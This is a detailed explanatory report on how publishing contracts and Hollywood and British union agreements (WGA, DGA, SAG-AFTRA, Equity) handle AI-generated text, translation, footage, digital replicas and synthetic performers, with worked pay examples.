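In the second case, suspected AI use was enough to end a book deal. In July 2026 the agency Europa Content withdrew its support for *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, a crime novel by Jerry Falade, because it could not verify that Falade had written all of it. Minotaur, a Macmillan imprint, cancelled a $2.4 million contract, according to the OECD's *US Publisher Cancels $2.4 Million Book Deal Over Suspected AI-Generated Content* (2026). This AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents cites suspicions raised by detection software and worries about copyright. Falade denied the accusations and called them racially motivated.

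The terms of that contract are not public either. If Minotaur relied on a promise of originality, it would normally have had to show that Falade had broken it, and being unable to verify a manuscript does not show that. A contract that lets the publisher reject any manuscript it finds unsatisfactory would have made cancellation much easier. The Guild warns translators about such subjective standards and advises them to ask for an objective one, such as "professionally competent and fit for publication". Novelists now have the same reason to ask for an objective standard, because detection software of disputed reliability can cast doubt on a book.

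Simon & Schuster made the opposite choice over *Daggermouth*, a bestselling romance that a researcher had run through the same kind of software. The publisher said that such tools produce false positives and stood by the author, H.M. Wolfe, who denied using AI. With no agreed rule, each publisher decides for itself how much suspicion to tolerate. An executive at one of the five largest US publishers told the Journal that the company had chosen not to add specific AI terms to its contracts because the field was changing so quickly. Without such terms, authors and publishers are left to argue over promises of originality written before chatbots were a concern.

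### Translators' and writers' bodies outside the United States

The strictest wording is in the 2025 model contract of the French literary translators' association (ATLF), which commits both publisher and translator not to use AI-based machine translation software to translate the work, even if the translator stays in control. Another article bars the publisher, and anyone it passes the rights to, from using AI tools to exploit those rights. The ATLF explains that this obliges a publisher to hire a human reader for the audiobook. Read literally, it might also stop the publisher from using AI to advertise the book, which the Guild expressly allows.

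A total ban is easier to apply to a corrected machine draft, since nobody needs to measure how much of it is human, but it also prohibits very small uses. In a survey of about 1,500 literary translators published by CEATL (2024), half had used AI tools on a literary project, mostly only a few times and for single phrases. A translator who checked one phrase in translation software would arguably break a contract with the French wording, while the Guild's clause would allow it.

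CEATL publishes principles and leaves contract wording largely to its national members. Its *Guidelines for fair translations contracts* (2018) contain no AI clause, but they suggest that translators guarantee "that they have done the translation themselves" and say that publishers should not alter a translation without the translator's consent. CEATL's *Déclaration sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2023) added demands for authorisation, payment and transparency.

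CEATL (2024) collected more practical advice from its member associations. They recommend a clause requiring the translator's consent before anyone uses AI on the text for translation, narration or cover art. They also say translators should avoid correcting machine drafts and, if they accept such work, should earn at least the rate for a human translation. At that rate, a publisher has less reason to use machine drafts, since it may save time but saves no money on the translator.

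Not every national association has written AI terms. The Dutch writers' union, Auteursbond, does not mention AI in its standard conditions for book translators, *Algemene Voorwaarden boekvertalers* (2025). The conditions require the translator's permission for any change to the text, so a translator could object if a publisher put a finished translation through an AI editor. But they would not stop a publisher from using AI to produce the translation in the first place. This was already an issue in the Netherlands. CEATL's *Artificial intelligence* lists a November 2024 open letter to the Dutch publisher Veen Bosch & Keuning about its use of AI to translate books into English.

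In Britain, the Society of Authors has advised its members to seek wider promises from publishers than the Guild's. The Bookseller reported in 2023 that the Society suggested publishers confirm they will not make substantial use of AI for any purpose connected with the book without consent. Its examples included proofreading, indexing, fact-checking and legal vetting, none of which the Guild's consent clauses mention. The Society also warned authors that publishers might ask whether they had used AI for a draft or rough translation.

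The Australian Society of Authors instead provides a sample schedule in which the two sides list the AI uses they will permit. The schedule comes with the society's model contracts for authors and illustrators, which it updated in June 2026 according to Books+Publishing's *ASA updates contract templates with AI clauses* (2026). A list avoids arguments about what counts as "substantial", provided the parties think of the right uses when they sign, but it will need revision as new tools appear.

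### When the alternative is no edition at all

The main commercial objection to these limits is that many books will never earn enough to pay a human translator or narrator. Suppose a translation costs $10,000 and the publisher makes $5 on each copy. The publisher must sell 2,000 copies to recover the cost. If a machine draft and a human corrector together cost $2,500, it must sell only 500. The publisher would then translate a book with 1,000 likely buyers only if it used AI.

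In March 2025 the academic publisher Taylor & Francis announced that it would use AI to translate books into English, concentrating on titles whose audience was too small to justify human translation, Publishers Weekly reported. The Authors Guild accepts part of this argument. It opposes replacing human creators, but concedes that some audiobooks would not earn enough to cover the cost of a human narrator, and it expects machine translation to make books available in languages they would otherwise not reach. Its clauses allow these uses if the author consents. The French contract has no such option, so the parties would have to rewrite it to permit them.

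The argument is much weaker for books whose publishers already pay for human translation. In a December 2025 statement published by Sud Culture, *Bradage de la traduction, plan social invisible*, the ATLF and a translators' collective said that the romance publisher Harlequin was ending work with dozens of its regular French translators. An outside agency, Fluent Planet, would run the books through translation software and hire freelancers to correct the output. The stated aim was to improve profitability. Some of the translators had worked for Harlequin for many years, so the company had evidently found human translation affordable. In Britain, 36% of translators in a 2024 Society of Authors survey said they had already lost work to generative AI, according to Slator's *GenAI in Literary Translation*.

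The translators' own clauses could not have prevented Harlequin's decision, because they apply only when a publisher has hired a translator, and Harlequin was no longer hiring translators for its next books. According to the ATLF's commentary, the original author, the foreign publisher or the agent can insist on a human translation when selling the French rights. The Guild's translation clause gives authors that power, but an author may have good reason to allow a machine translation, since it could bring new readers and some extra income while the translator bears the loss.

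## Writing credit, pay and creative control when studios use AI

A studio bound by the WGA's contract may use AI to write a script, but the AI-generated text cannot lower the minimum fee of the writer who takes over or weaken that writer's claim to credit. The studio therefore saves less than it might expect. Screenwriters won this rule in 2023, and their current contract keeps it until 2030. The directors' contract requires the director to be a person and, since 2026, has also put that person in charge of AI-generated footage.

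### What AI-generated text does not count as

The rule for writers is Article 72 of the agreement the WGA (2023) signed with the AMPTP after the strike. It relies on four terms that already determined a screenwriter's pay and credit.

| Term | Meaning | What Article 72 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Literary material | Stories, treatments, scripts and other writing that the contract covers when a writer produces it | Text produced by AI does not count |
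| Assigned material | Existing material that a company gives a writer to work from, which can lower the minimum fee | AI-generated text does not lower the fee |
| Source material | An earlier work on which a script is based, such as a novel, which affects the writing credit | AI-generated text does not affect the credit |
| Separated rights | Rights that the writer of an original story keeps although the studio owns the script, such as publishing it as a book | AI-generated text cannot disqualify the writer |

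The first exclusion follows from the definition of "writer", because the companies agreed that an AI is not a person and therefore cannot be one. The exclusion also covers earlier WGA contracts, so a studio cannot argue that a draft it generated with AI in 2022 counted under the old rules.

The other three are narrower, applying when a company gives a writer AI-generated text that nobody has yet published or exploited and instructs the writer to base a script on it. In 2026 the WGA and the studios amended only the paragraph on meetings, adding the duty to report some training licences.

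### The price of a rewrite

Suppose a studio uses AI to generate a complete screenplay for a film that will cost at least $5 million, then hires a writer in December 2026 to rewrite it. The WGA's *Schedule of Minimums* (2026) sets the lowest fee for an ordinary rewrite at $46,152. Under Article 72, the studio must instead pay the screenplay minimum of $103,822, plus $23,077 because the writer had no assigned material, for a total of $126,899.

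| | If the AI draft counted as an ordinary script | Under Article 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum fee, film costing $5 million or more | $46,152 | $126,899 |
| Minimum fee, cheaper film | $30,273 | $61,990 |
| Credit | The writer competes for credit with whoever supplied the draft | The writer is the first writer of the screenplay |
| Residuals on $10 million of receipts | $60,000, if the supplier of the draft took half | $120,000 for a sole credited writer |

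Residuals depend on credit. A film's credited writers share 1.2% of what the distributor receives from television, streaming and online rental, but get nothing from the cinema release. The $60,000 is hypothetical because it assumes that a producer who generated the draft would have won an equal share of the credit. A writer who lost the credit altogether would receive no residuals.

The fees in the table slightly overstate how generous the rule is, because the screenplay minimum covers two drafts and the rewrite minimum covers one. For the first draft alone, the writer would get $92,305, twice the rewrite fee. The 2026 contract also created a higher minimum of $57,500 for a "page-one rewrite", which the WGA (2026) describes as replacing all or nearly all of an existing script. A poor AI draft might need such a rewrite. But the higher rate applies only if the writer's contract uses that term,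 so without Article 72 a studio could have left it out and paid $46,152.

The writer in the example may not remain the only credited writer. If the studio hires a second writer to revise the new script, it can pay that person the ordinary rewrite fee, because the script is now literary material written by a human. The WGA then considers both writers' work when it decides the credit.

Separated rights also depend partly on credit. A film writer who receives a story or "Written by" credit can claim them. A company that disputes the claim must send the WGA a copy of the assigned material, and an AI-generated draft would not support the company's objection.

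In television, a studio might generate only the story with AI and ask a writer for the script. Article 72 then requires the studio to pay at least the minimum for story and script together, not the minimum for a script alone. For a one-hour prime-time episode on a main network, that is $47,460 instead of $31,225. Since a 2026 change to residuals, a writer credited only for the script also receives the whole fixed residual if nobody has a story credit. Previously, a studio could avoid paying the story portion whenever no writer had earned it.

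All these fees are minimums, so they don't protect the higher rates some writers charge. If a writer normally charges $400,000 for a first draft and $200,000 for a rewrite, a studio could offer $200,000 to rewrite an AI-generated screenplay and still pay well above the $126,899 minimum. The WGA tells members that a company cannot hand them an AI-generated screenplay and "pay you a rewrite fee", but the contract secures only the credit and the separated rights for this writer. The writer or the writer's agent would have to bargain for the other $200,000.

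### Fewer writers at full price

Article 72 protects the pay of writers a studio hires, but it doesn't require the studio to hire as many as before. A studio might once have paid one writer $126,899 for an original screenplay and another $46,152 to revise it. If the studio instead generates the first draft with AI and pays one writer $126,899 to rewrite it, it complies with Article 72 but hires one writer instead of two.

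Article 72 also does not forbid a studio to film an AI-generated script without hiring a writer. The law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Inside the WGA and AMPTP collective bargaining agreement* (2023), states that AI "cannot write or rewrite literary material". That is true by definition, because nothing an AI writes counts as literary material, but readers could easily mistake it for a ban. The lack of copyright in AI-generated text probably deters studios more, and Article 72 itself lets companies reject uses of AI that could harm a work's copyright.

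The contract also gives television writers some protection against job losses by setting minimum numbers of writers. DLA Piper notes that, under the 2023 terms, most series must employ at least three writer-producers, and longer series must employ more writers. A separate rule requires many series to have two writers besides the showrunner (the head writer) during production, and the 2026 contract extends that rule to more series. A studio that uses AI to generate an outline for every episode must still meet these minimums. But the staffing rule does not apply when one writer or team writes the whole series, and films have no equivalent.

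There is little evidence that the large studios had tested these rules by 2025. Written By, the magazine of the WGA's western branch, reported that the union had met every major studio individually, as the 2023 contract allows, and had seen no evidence that they were generating scripts or assigning writers to work from AI-generated material. This is useful evidence because members as well as studios can report such assignments to the union, but it is less informative about smaller companies. The pay rule may have deterred the studios, or they may not yet have wanted AI-generated scripts.

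### Published text, notes and ideas

The protections on pay and credit no longer apply once someone has published the AI-generated text. If an independent publisher releases an AI-generated novel and a studio buys the film rights, the novel can be assigned material and source material like any other book. A writer hired to adapt it would be guaranteed a minimum of $103,822 instead of $126,899, might have to share credit with the source, and could lose the separated rights.

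Each company promises not to publish or exploit AI-generated text "for the purposes of evading this provision". A studio would probably break this promise if it posted a generated story on an obscure website a week before hiring a writer. The promise would be much harder to apply to a studio that sold the story as an e-book for six months, because the WGA would have to show why the studio had published it. The independent publisher in the first example made no such promise.

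If the published text were a screenplay, the studio might try to pay only for a rewrite. The WGA could answer that there was no screenplay to rewrite, because AI-generated text is never literary material, published or not. Both worked examples in Article 72 involve unpublished text, so they do not settle the question.

Article 72 also limits the duty to disclose AI-generated material to unpublished text that the company instructs the writer to use as the basis for a script. In its guide for members, the WGA describes the duty more broadly, saying that a company must disclose whether any material it gives a writer is AI-generated or includes AI-generated text. Under the narrower wording, an executive who sends a generated outline "for inspiration" could argue that this was no instruction. If the executive later rejected a draft for departing from the outline, the WGA would have a good argument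 that it was one.

Studios are more likely to use AI to write notes on a draft. A studio could run a writer's draft through a chatbot and send back the resulting criticism under an executive's name. Because the writer is revising their own script, the notes are hardly its "basis", so the studio probably does not have to disclose that AI wrote them. The writer's fee would not change, but the writer may spend weeks answering objections that nobody at the studio holds.

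Studios can also use AI before a writer has a contract. A studio might use it to summarise and rank 500 submitted scripts, and a writer could lose the job because of a bad summary. Or an executive could generate twenty film ideas with a chatbot, choose one and describe it to a writer over lunch. Article 72 covers neither case, since the studio gives the writer no written material to work from. If the executive types up the idea in their own words, the studio may claim that a person wrote it, and the WGA would need the chatbot's records to prove otherwise.

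The WGA can ask about all of these practices at its twice-yearly meetings with each company. It specifically advises members to refuse when a studio asks to transcribe a pitch with AI, because it considers a transcript equivalent to written material, which a writer should not leave behind without pay.

### Whether the writer uses AI

A company cannot require a writer to use a program such as ChatGPT to write a script as a condition of employment. It can require the use of a program that does not generate script text, such as a plagiarism detector. A writer who wants to use generative AI needs the company's consent and must follow its policies. Those policies also apply when a studio buys a finished script from a professional writer.

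If the studio agrees to a writer's use of AI, the result counts as the writer's own literary material, even where it includes AI-generated passages. There is no cap on those passages like the 5% that the Authors Guild suggests for books. A writer could therefore generate most of a screenplay with the studio's approval and still receive the full fee, so the studio would get no discount on the first script. The next writer would receive only a rewrite fee.

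A writer who uses AI secretly takes a much bigger risk. The rule that treats the finished script as literary material applies only to use "with the consent of the Company". A studio that found generated scenes could argue that they were not literary material and that it owed nothing for them. The consent requirement is one-sided, since a studio can generate a script without asking any writer.

The WGA negotiates terms for animated projects separately, and much animation work falls under another union, the Animation Guild. In the Animation Guild's 2024 contract, studios kept the right to require employees to use AI but accepted duties to notify and consult them. An animation employee can therefore question an order to use AI but cannot refuse it, as a screenwriter can under Article 72 of the WGA contract. In a 2023 policy statement, the Writers' Guild of Great Britain asked AI developers to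 credit the writers whose work had contributed to generated content. The request was not binding, but it would give human authors a credit for AI-generated text, whereas the WGA contract gives such text no place in the credits.

### Directors and AI-generated footage

A director's contribution is harder to separate from other people's than a script is, so the DGA's terms concern who does the work. According to *DGA Delivers Details of Contract Terms on Artificial Intelligence*, a Variety report from 2023, that year's contract established that generative AI is not a "person" and cannot take over members' duties. It also barred employers from using AI in creative elements of a production without consulting the director, and provided for two meetings a year. The DGA (2026) renewed these terms.

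The duty to consult the director does not require the producer to get the director's consent. A producer who proposes an AI-generated background, listens to the director's objections and uses it anyway has probably complied. The 2023 wording also left room for dispute over who should supervise generated footage, since a producer could treat it as a visual effect and order it directly from a supplier.

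In *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026), a guide for television directors, the DGA sums up the change in the 2026 contract as "footage is footage", meaning that the director directs it whether it comes from a camera or a computer. Under this term, if a series needs a generated shot of a flooded city, the director decides how it should look and move, much as they would with a crew on location. A companion DGA guide on preparing an episode adds that directors must be consulted on every creative decision, including costumes, props and special effects, whatever the technology.

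The DGA calls this the director's "control" over AI footage, while the Miami Herald described a duty to have directors "oversee" it. The difference matters if a director does not want the shot generated at all. The union says AI does not weaken directors' existing creative rights, which the DGA's *Basic Agreement of 2023* (2023) defines as the rights to contribute to all the creative elements of a film and to help shape them into a whole. On that reading, the director can insist on directing the shot of the flooded city but not on having the studio build and flood a set.

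A director can raise that objection more effectively before taking the job. TheWrap reported that studios must now disclose, while negotiating a director's employment, whether and how they will use AI on the project. A well-known director could demand a promise to film certain scenes with a camera. Someone offered one episode of a long-running series has less leverage, but can still turn the job down knowing what it involves. A writer, by contrast, may learn about an AI-generated draft only when the studio hands it over.

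The term promises that a person will perform members' duties, but it does less for the DGA's other members because AI can eliminate those duties. If a studio generates a battle that it would otherwise have filmed over ten days, the director still directs the battle, but the assistant directors lose ten days of organising extras, vehicles and stunts. The new contract includes an employer-funded training programme, which Jackson Lewis describes as helping directors adapt to AI. The programme may prepare them to supervise generated scenes, but it will not replace the assistant directors' lost shooting days.

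## Consent and payment for digital replicas of screen performers

Under SAG-AFTRA's film and television contract, a producer must get an actor's consent to make a digital replica, and again to use it in scenes the actor did not perform. In many cases the producer must also pay for the days the actor would have worked. The union won these terms in 2023 and closed several gaps in them in 2026. But a producer can still require an actor to agree to a scan to get the part.

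### Replicas made on the job and replicas made elsewhere

SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Memorandum of Agreement* (2023) sets different rules for employment-based replicas, which are made as part of an actor's job on a film or series, and independently created replicas, which appear in a film that did not employ the actor. The actor may own an independently created replica and license it to the producer.

An employment-based replica remains employment-based when the producer reuses it, as SAG-AFTRA told members in 2024. A studio that scans an actor for a thriller and wants to use the replica in a comedy five years later cannot switch to the rules for independently created replicas, which were looser until 2026.

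The 2023 definition of an employment-based replica required the performer's "physical participation", which normally meant a scan. A producer who used footage already shot for a film to generate a new scene with its lead actor could therefore argue that neither the rules for employment-based replicas nor those for independently created ones applied. The replica would not be employment-based, because the actor took no part in making it, and it would not be independently created, because the actor had a job on the film.

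According to the Association of Talent Agents, the 2026 contract now treats a replica made from the film's own footage as employment-based, even if nobody scanned the actor. Without that change, a producer who could build a replica from ordinary footage would have had a good reason to avoid scanning anyone.

A producer does not need consent for an independently created replica where the First Amendment to the US Constitution would protect the use, for instance in satire or a docudrama. This contract would therefore not prevent a satirical film from including a replica of a famous actor who had refused to appear in it.

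### Asking for the scan

A producer must give an actor at least 48 hours' notice of a scan, or tell them on hiring if the scan is less than 48 hours away. The request for consent must be "clear and conspicuous", and the actor must sign or initial it separately from the rest of the contract. SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI* explains that a paragraph in bold type is not enough without that separate signature.

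Time spent on a scan counts as working time. If the actor has no other work that day, the producer normally owes a full day's pay, or half a day's pay for a session of up to four hours that the producer scheduled to suit the actor. The producer owes nothing extra for a scan during a period for which the actor's pay is already guaranteed.

Since 2026 a producer must also have an "articulable business reason" for seeking consent to a scan, such as a planned scene in which the character meets a younger self. This should discourage studios from scanning a whole cast just to build a library. The requirement is easy to meet, though, since "we may need to reshoot when the actor is unavailable" is also a business reason. The producer does not have to volunteer the reason when hiring, so an actor who wants to know it must ask, and the Association of Talent Agents mentions no duty to answer.

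### Describing the use

An actor's consent to a scan does not cover any use of the replica. To use the replica in new footage, the producer must get separate consent based on a "reasonably specific description of the intended use". The actor's employment contract can include both consents if the replica is for the same film.

The contract gives no sample description. These two invented ones, for an actor playing a doctor, would probably fall on opposite sides of the line:

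- **Specific enough:** "In scene 42 the replica will sit at the kitchen table and read the letter aloud, using the dialogue on pages 61 and 62 of the script dated 3 March."
- **Too vague:** "The producer may use the replica in additional scenes as the story requires."

SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101* says the description should let performers judge whether they are comfortable with the use. The actor playing the doctor can do that with the description of scene 42, but the vague version could cover anything from a walk down a corridor to a murder. If the producer later turns the letter into a confession, the original consent no longer covers the scene and the producer has to ask again.

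A description such as "two further conversations between the doctor and her sister, in keeping with the character" would be a harder case. The actor would know the number of scenes and who was in them, but not what the doctor would say. Members worried that the word "reasonably" would let producers use descriptions this vague. SAG-AFTRA replied that it was confident an arbitrator would require a specific description. An actor would be safer asking for the script pages before signing.

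Some uses need no consent under these rules. A producer can use a replica for a stunt that would seriously endanger a person, or where the audience cannot recognise the actor, as with a masked character. The contract treats both as established visual effects practice. It also exempts ordinary post-production work such as changing timing, removing noise, altering a costume or making "an adjustment in dialogue". That phrase clearly covers changing "Tuesday" to "Thursday", but probably not giving a character a new speech. The 2023 text also exempted replicas used for dubbing into other languages, but the 2026 contract removes this exemption for films that start shooting from July 2027.

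### Which script counts

The largest exception is for footage that remains "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded". It allows a producer to fix a line that the microphone didn't pick up without contacting the actor. But the 2023 text didn't specify which script counted. A producer could film a doctor comforting a patient, rewrite the scene months later so that she threatens him, use a replica to make the change, and then claim that the exception applied because the result matched the new script.

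Under the 2026 contract, "scripted" refers only to a script that the producer gave the performer on or before the last day they performed the scene. The rewritten threat would therefore need consent. A producer who wanted to choose between versions of the scene later could still give the performer several before that day, but the performer would then know about them and could object before filming. The parties also kept the word "substantially", so they may still disagree about how far a scene can differ from the script the performer received.

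### Paying for days the actor did not work

If a replica performs scenes that the actor would otherwise have performed in person, the producer must estimate how many days the actor would have needed. The estimate must be in good faith and use objective criteria. For each estimated day, the producer pays the actor's own daily rate or the union minimum, whichever is higher.

A 3% rise on 1 July 2026 took the minimum for a day performer from $1,246 to about $1,283. If an actor works on a film for one day at that rate and the producer then uses a replica of the actor for another sixteen pages of the script, the producer owes the actor for the days those pages would have taken to film. If the production films about four pages a day, that is four days, or 4 × $1,283 = $5,132, on top of pay for the day on set.

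| Actor and use | Extra pay for the replica |
|---|---|
| Day performer on the minimum, four estimated days | $5,132 |
| Day performer who negotiated $2,000 a day, four estimated days | $8,000 |
| Guest actor in a major role on a one-hour series, who works three days while the replica does the equivalent of three more | Nothing, because the actor's fee would have covered all six days |
| Film actor on a large flat fee, under what the contract calls Schedule F | Nothing, unless the actor negotiated it |
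| Actor whom the producer moves from the front seat of a car to the back in a scene they performed | Nothing |

Even when the producer pays for every estimated day, a replica can be cheaper than the actor. The estimate leaves out overtime and any pay that the union's rules on consecutive employment require for the days between scenes. If the four days of filming had been spread over eight working days and those rules applied, the actor would have earned $10,264 in person, twice what they earn for the replica.

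The producer also makes the estimate. If it had estimated two days instead of four, the actor would have received $2,566. To challenge the estimate, the actor would need to know how quickly the production normally films, which the producer knows much better.

The payment counts as wages. The actor also earns residuals if the replica's scenes stay in the film and the same work in person would have earned them, so the actor has a financial interest in how much of the replica's performance is kept in the final cut.

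SAG-AFTRA's 2025 contract for commercials sets the pay for a digital replica at 1.5 session fees per commercial, so nobody has to estimate how long filming would have taken. A session fee is the basic payment for performing in a commercial. An advertiser that puts a replica in five commercials would owe 7.5 session fees, and the actor can check that figure by counting the commercials. A flat rate suits commercials because they are all short. It would work badly for films, where one replica might only cross a street and another might have a major role in half the story.

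### Using the replica in another film

When a producer first hires an actor, it cannot obtain consent to use the actor's digital replica in other films. Before the new use, the producer must describe it to the actor, obtain signed consent and negotiate a separate payment. The minimum payment is the day performer rate, with residuals where they apply. If the new use, such as a commercial, is covered by another SAG-AFTRA contract, the minimums in that contract apply instead.

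An actor employed under Schedule F has no guaranteed minimum payment for later uses of a replica made during that job. But the producer still needs the actor's consent for those uses, so the actor can refuse until the producer offers an acceptable fee.

An exception covers projects that the producer identifies from the start as a group, such as a trilogy. The actor can then consent to all three films when hired, if the producer describes how the replica will be used in each. If the actor is alive when the second film goes into production, the consent is valid only if the producer also hires them for that film. A producer therefore cannot hire an actor for the first film only and rely on the replica for the other two while the actor is alive.

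For independently created replicas, the 2023 contract required consent and contributions to the union's benefit plans but set no minimum pay, so a little-known actor could have agreed to a token fee. The 2026 contract makes the day performer rate the minimum and adds residuals if a person giving the same performance would have earned them. However, the Association of Talent Agents mentions no duty to estimate how many days the role would have taken to film. The guaranteed minimum for a thirty-day role might therefore be one day's pay of $1,283 rather than $38,490, so the actor's main protection is again the right to refuse.

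### After the actor dies

An actor's consent remains valid after death unless the actor explicitly limited it when consenting. If an actor agreed to the use of a replica in all three parts of a trilogy and died after the first, the studio could still use the replica in the other two as described in the consent.

After an actor dies, the producer must ask whoever controls the actor's rights, usually the estate, to consent to any use the actor had not approved. If the producer cannot identify or find that person, it can ask the union, SAG-AFTRA. Some members objected to the union having this power and asked why consent should not end at death. SAG-AFTRA answered that the law often gives performers little protection after death, particularly against uses in films, and that the contract adds some. It also promised to make sure that a producer had tried every reasonable way to find the representative,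 and expected to set up a system for members to leave instructions.

### Storage, sale and strikes

A producer may keep an employment-based replica for years after the film's release. The 2023 contract did not regulate storage, so the union pointed members to state privacy laws. Producers must now restrict access to people with a legitimate business need and make "commercially reasonable efforts" to prevent unauthorised access, use or copying. They may not use fingerprints, palm prints or iris scans for purposes unrelated to the film, except in security devices on set. The Association of Talent Agents lists no duty to delete a replica once the film is finished.

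If a studio sold a replica to a company that had never signed a SAG-AFTRA contract, the buyer might owe the actor nothing under that contract, because a contract generally binds only its parties (the doctrine of privity). In 2024 SAG-AFTRA took the position that the actor's rights still apply after a sale, so the buyer would need the same consent. The 2026 contract strengthens the union's position by keeping the seller responsible for what happens after the sale, unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer promises in writing to honour the replica terms and accept arbitration. The union has 21 days to respond and cannot unreasonably refuse.

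This works well if a large studio sells the replica, because the actor can still claim against a solvent company, but it is less useful if a small production company goes bankrupt. The union had warned members in its answers about the 2023 contract that bankruptcy law might create exceptions.

The strike terms changed more. Under the 2023 contract, an actor who had consented to a use of their replica before a strike could not withdraw that consent during the strike, so a studio could have kept making those scenes. A studio with enough signed consents could have finished at least some films, though SAG-AFTRA insisted that the rule would not weaken a strike.

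TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* reported that the 2026 contract forbids producers from replacing a performer with a replica during a strike. The ban applies only if the use requires consent and the performer could refuse to work. A studio could therefore still use replicas for dangerous stunts or to repair a scene that stays substantially as scripted. Strikes tend to begin after a contract has expired, so the union may have to show that the ban continues after this one expires in June 2030.

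### Background actors

GZERO Media's *Deal struck for digital Hollywood* described a fear that studios would scan performers once and use the images forever without paying, and said background actors were the most likely to be affected. A producer can more easily reuse a face in a crowd because the audience is unlikely to notice the repetition.

Background actors have the same rights as other performers to notice, consent and a description of the use. The 2026 terms on strikes, security, sale and replicas made without a scan also cover them, but their pay is worse. If the producer scans a background actor on a day when they are not otherwise working, they receive a day's pay. SAG-AFTRA acknowledges that this payment also covers use of the replica as a background figure in the same film, so the actor earns no more if it appears in six crowd scenes than in one.

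If the producer gives a background actor's replica a principal role, the producer must pay the actor as a principal performer for the estimated number of days, plus any residuals. To use the replica in another film, the producer needs fresh consent and must pay at least the background minimum for a day.

To protect jobs, the contract sets a minimum number of background actors whom the producer must hire on union terms for a scene, and replicas cannot count towards it. If the minimum were 80 and the scene needed a crowd of 500, the producer would have to hire 80 people but could create the other 420 digitally. The replica terms do not apply to "tiling", a long-established technique in which filmmakers repeat footage of a small crowd to fill a large space.

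A producer also may not use a replica to avoid hiring the person it depicts. SAG-AFTRA pointed to this rule when members complained that one day's pay was too little for scenes that can take several days to film. Under the rule, a producer who would have hired an actor for a week must still do so. But background actors usually have no promise of further days, so they would have trouble proving that a producer would have called them back. The required number of hires is easier to enforce because someone can count the people on set.

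### Consent as a condition of being hired

The main objection to all these terms is that an actor who needs the work may not be free to refuse. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Consent* (2024) told members that some producers had made scanning a condition of employment even before the contract, but "were less open about it". The union sees it as a gain that actors now learn about the scan in advance and can decide whether they still want the job.

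Advance notice helps an actor who has other offers, but an actor with no other work that month can hardly afford to act on it. The contract requires only 48 hours' notice, so the actor may already have accepted the part and turned down other work by the time it arrives.

The contract limits what a producer can demand when hiring an actor. Before 2023, small print might have given a studio permission to use an actor's "simulated likeness and voice". SAG-AFTRA considered such language void but had no arbitration ruling to confirm it. Now an actor under pressure can sign away only the uses the producer has described, in that film and in any sequels identified at the start. If the producer later asks to use the replica in another film, the actor can refuse without losing the original job.

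Consent is weakest for uses in the film itself. A star can strike the scanning clause from the contract and keep the part, but an actor hired for one day probably can't. SAG-AFTRA could have sought a rule against rejecting anyone who refuses a scan, but a producer could easily say it preferred another actor. The union defended its decision not to seek a complete ban on AI, arguing that US labour law limits what it can bargain over and that a ban could have unintended consequences. Its negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, said in November 2023 that the deal "does not block AI" but protects performers' rights to consent, pay and employment, as eNCA reported.

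Refusal is more effective when many actors refuse together, because the producer cannot hire someone else as easily. British performers threatened to refuse scanning together in Equity's ballot, and the union then negotiated its own consent terms.

### The British offer compared

The November 2026 offer from Pact would give British film and television performers their first AI terms under this agreement. According to EconoTimes, Equity's public summary confirms that the offer protects digital likenesses but doesn't give the details. EconoTimes takes those details from a Guardian report. Cedar News' *Actors in UK to get more rights over their ‘digital replicas’* (2026) quotes some of the wording. The offer may still contain terms that the table marks as "not reported".

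| Matter | SAG-AFTRA contract, July 2026 to June 2030 | Equity-Pact offer, January 2027 to December 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Needed for the scan and for new footage; separate consent for other films, except identified sequels | Needed for each project, with no "blanket consent" |
| Description of the use | "Reasonably specific" | Not reported |
| Payment | Estimated days at the actor's rate or the minimum, with exceptions | Due when a producer uses the replica; amount not reported |
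| Notice and reason for a scan | 48 hours; an "articulable business reason" | Not reported |
| Replicas made without a scan | Covered | Not reported |
| Access | Limited to people with a legitimate business need | The same |
| Sale of the replica | Seller stays responsible unless the union approves the buyer | Not reported |
| Strikes | No use where consent is required and the performer could refuse to work | No use where consent is required |
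| AI training | Notice of some licences, and discussion of pay | No explicit protection |

The British negotiators seem to have worked from the American text, because the British strike ban applies "in any circumstance where consent is required for such use", and the agents' summary of the SAG-AFTRA contract has the same phrase. The British version may be slightly wider, because the reports do not mention the American condition that the performer could refuse to work.

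Equity said in June that it would "accept no less than the global industry standard", Wiggin reported. The reported terms meet that standard on consent for each project, access and strikes. The most important unknown is how much performers will be paid. A duty to pay for a replica could mean a day's wages for each day of work saved, as in Hollywood, or a single small fee.

Creamer quotes Equity's general secretary, Paul W Fleming, calling the terms "the best AI provisions in the business", but that is hard to accept on AI training. Equity had sought a right of informed consent, and Screen Daily reported its complaint that Pact had not given adequate assurances. According to EconoTimes, the union has since told members that the offer contains no explicit protection against such training. SAG-AFTRA did not win a right of consent either, but it will be told about some of the licences.

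Contract wording also matters more in Britain because the law gives actors less protection. EconoTimes cites a government report which found that UK law provides no general right to a person's own image. Where the Pact terms leave a gap, an actor would again have to bargain alone for a rider to fill it.

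## Limits on performers generated entirely by AI

The rules on digital replicas rely on the actor's consent. A synthetic performer copies no identifiable person, so the producer has nobody to ask. Actors who might have got the part lose out, but they will rarely know it. SAG-AFTRA's film and television contract therefore gives most rights over synthetic performers to the union, not to individual actors. The contract doesn't ban synthetic performers, but under the 2026 terms a producer must justify using one in a human role.

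### What counts as a "Synthetic"

The 2023 contract used the term "Synthetic Performer", which the 2026 contract shortened to "Synthetic". According to the Association of Talent Agents, a character must meet every part of the definition. The table shows how the definition applies to three invented characters, all made with generative AI.

| Part of the definition | Silent man in a crowd | Dragon | Detective with an actor's voice |
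|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly seems to be a human performer, as the producer intended | Yes, if the audience can see him properly | No | Yes |
| Not recognisable as a real performer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No real person supplies the voice | Yes | Yes, if AI generates its roar | No |
| The producer has hired no performer for the role | Yes | Yes | Arguably no |
| Result | A Synthetic | Not a Synthetic | Not a Synthetic |

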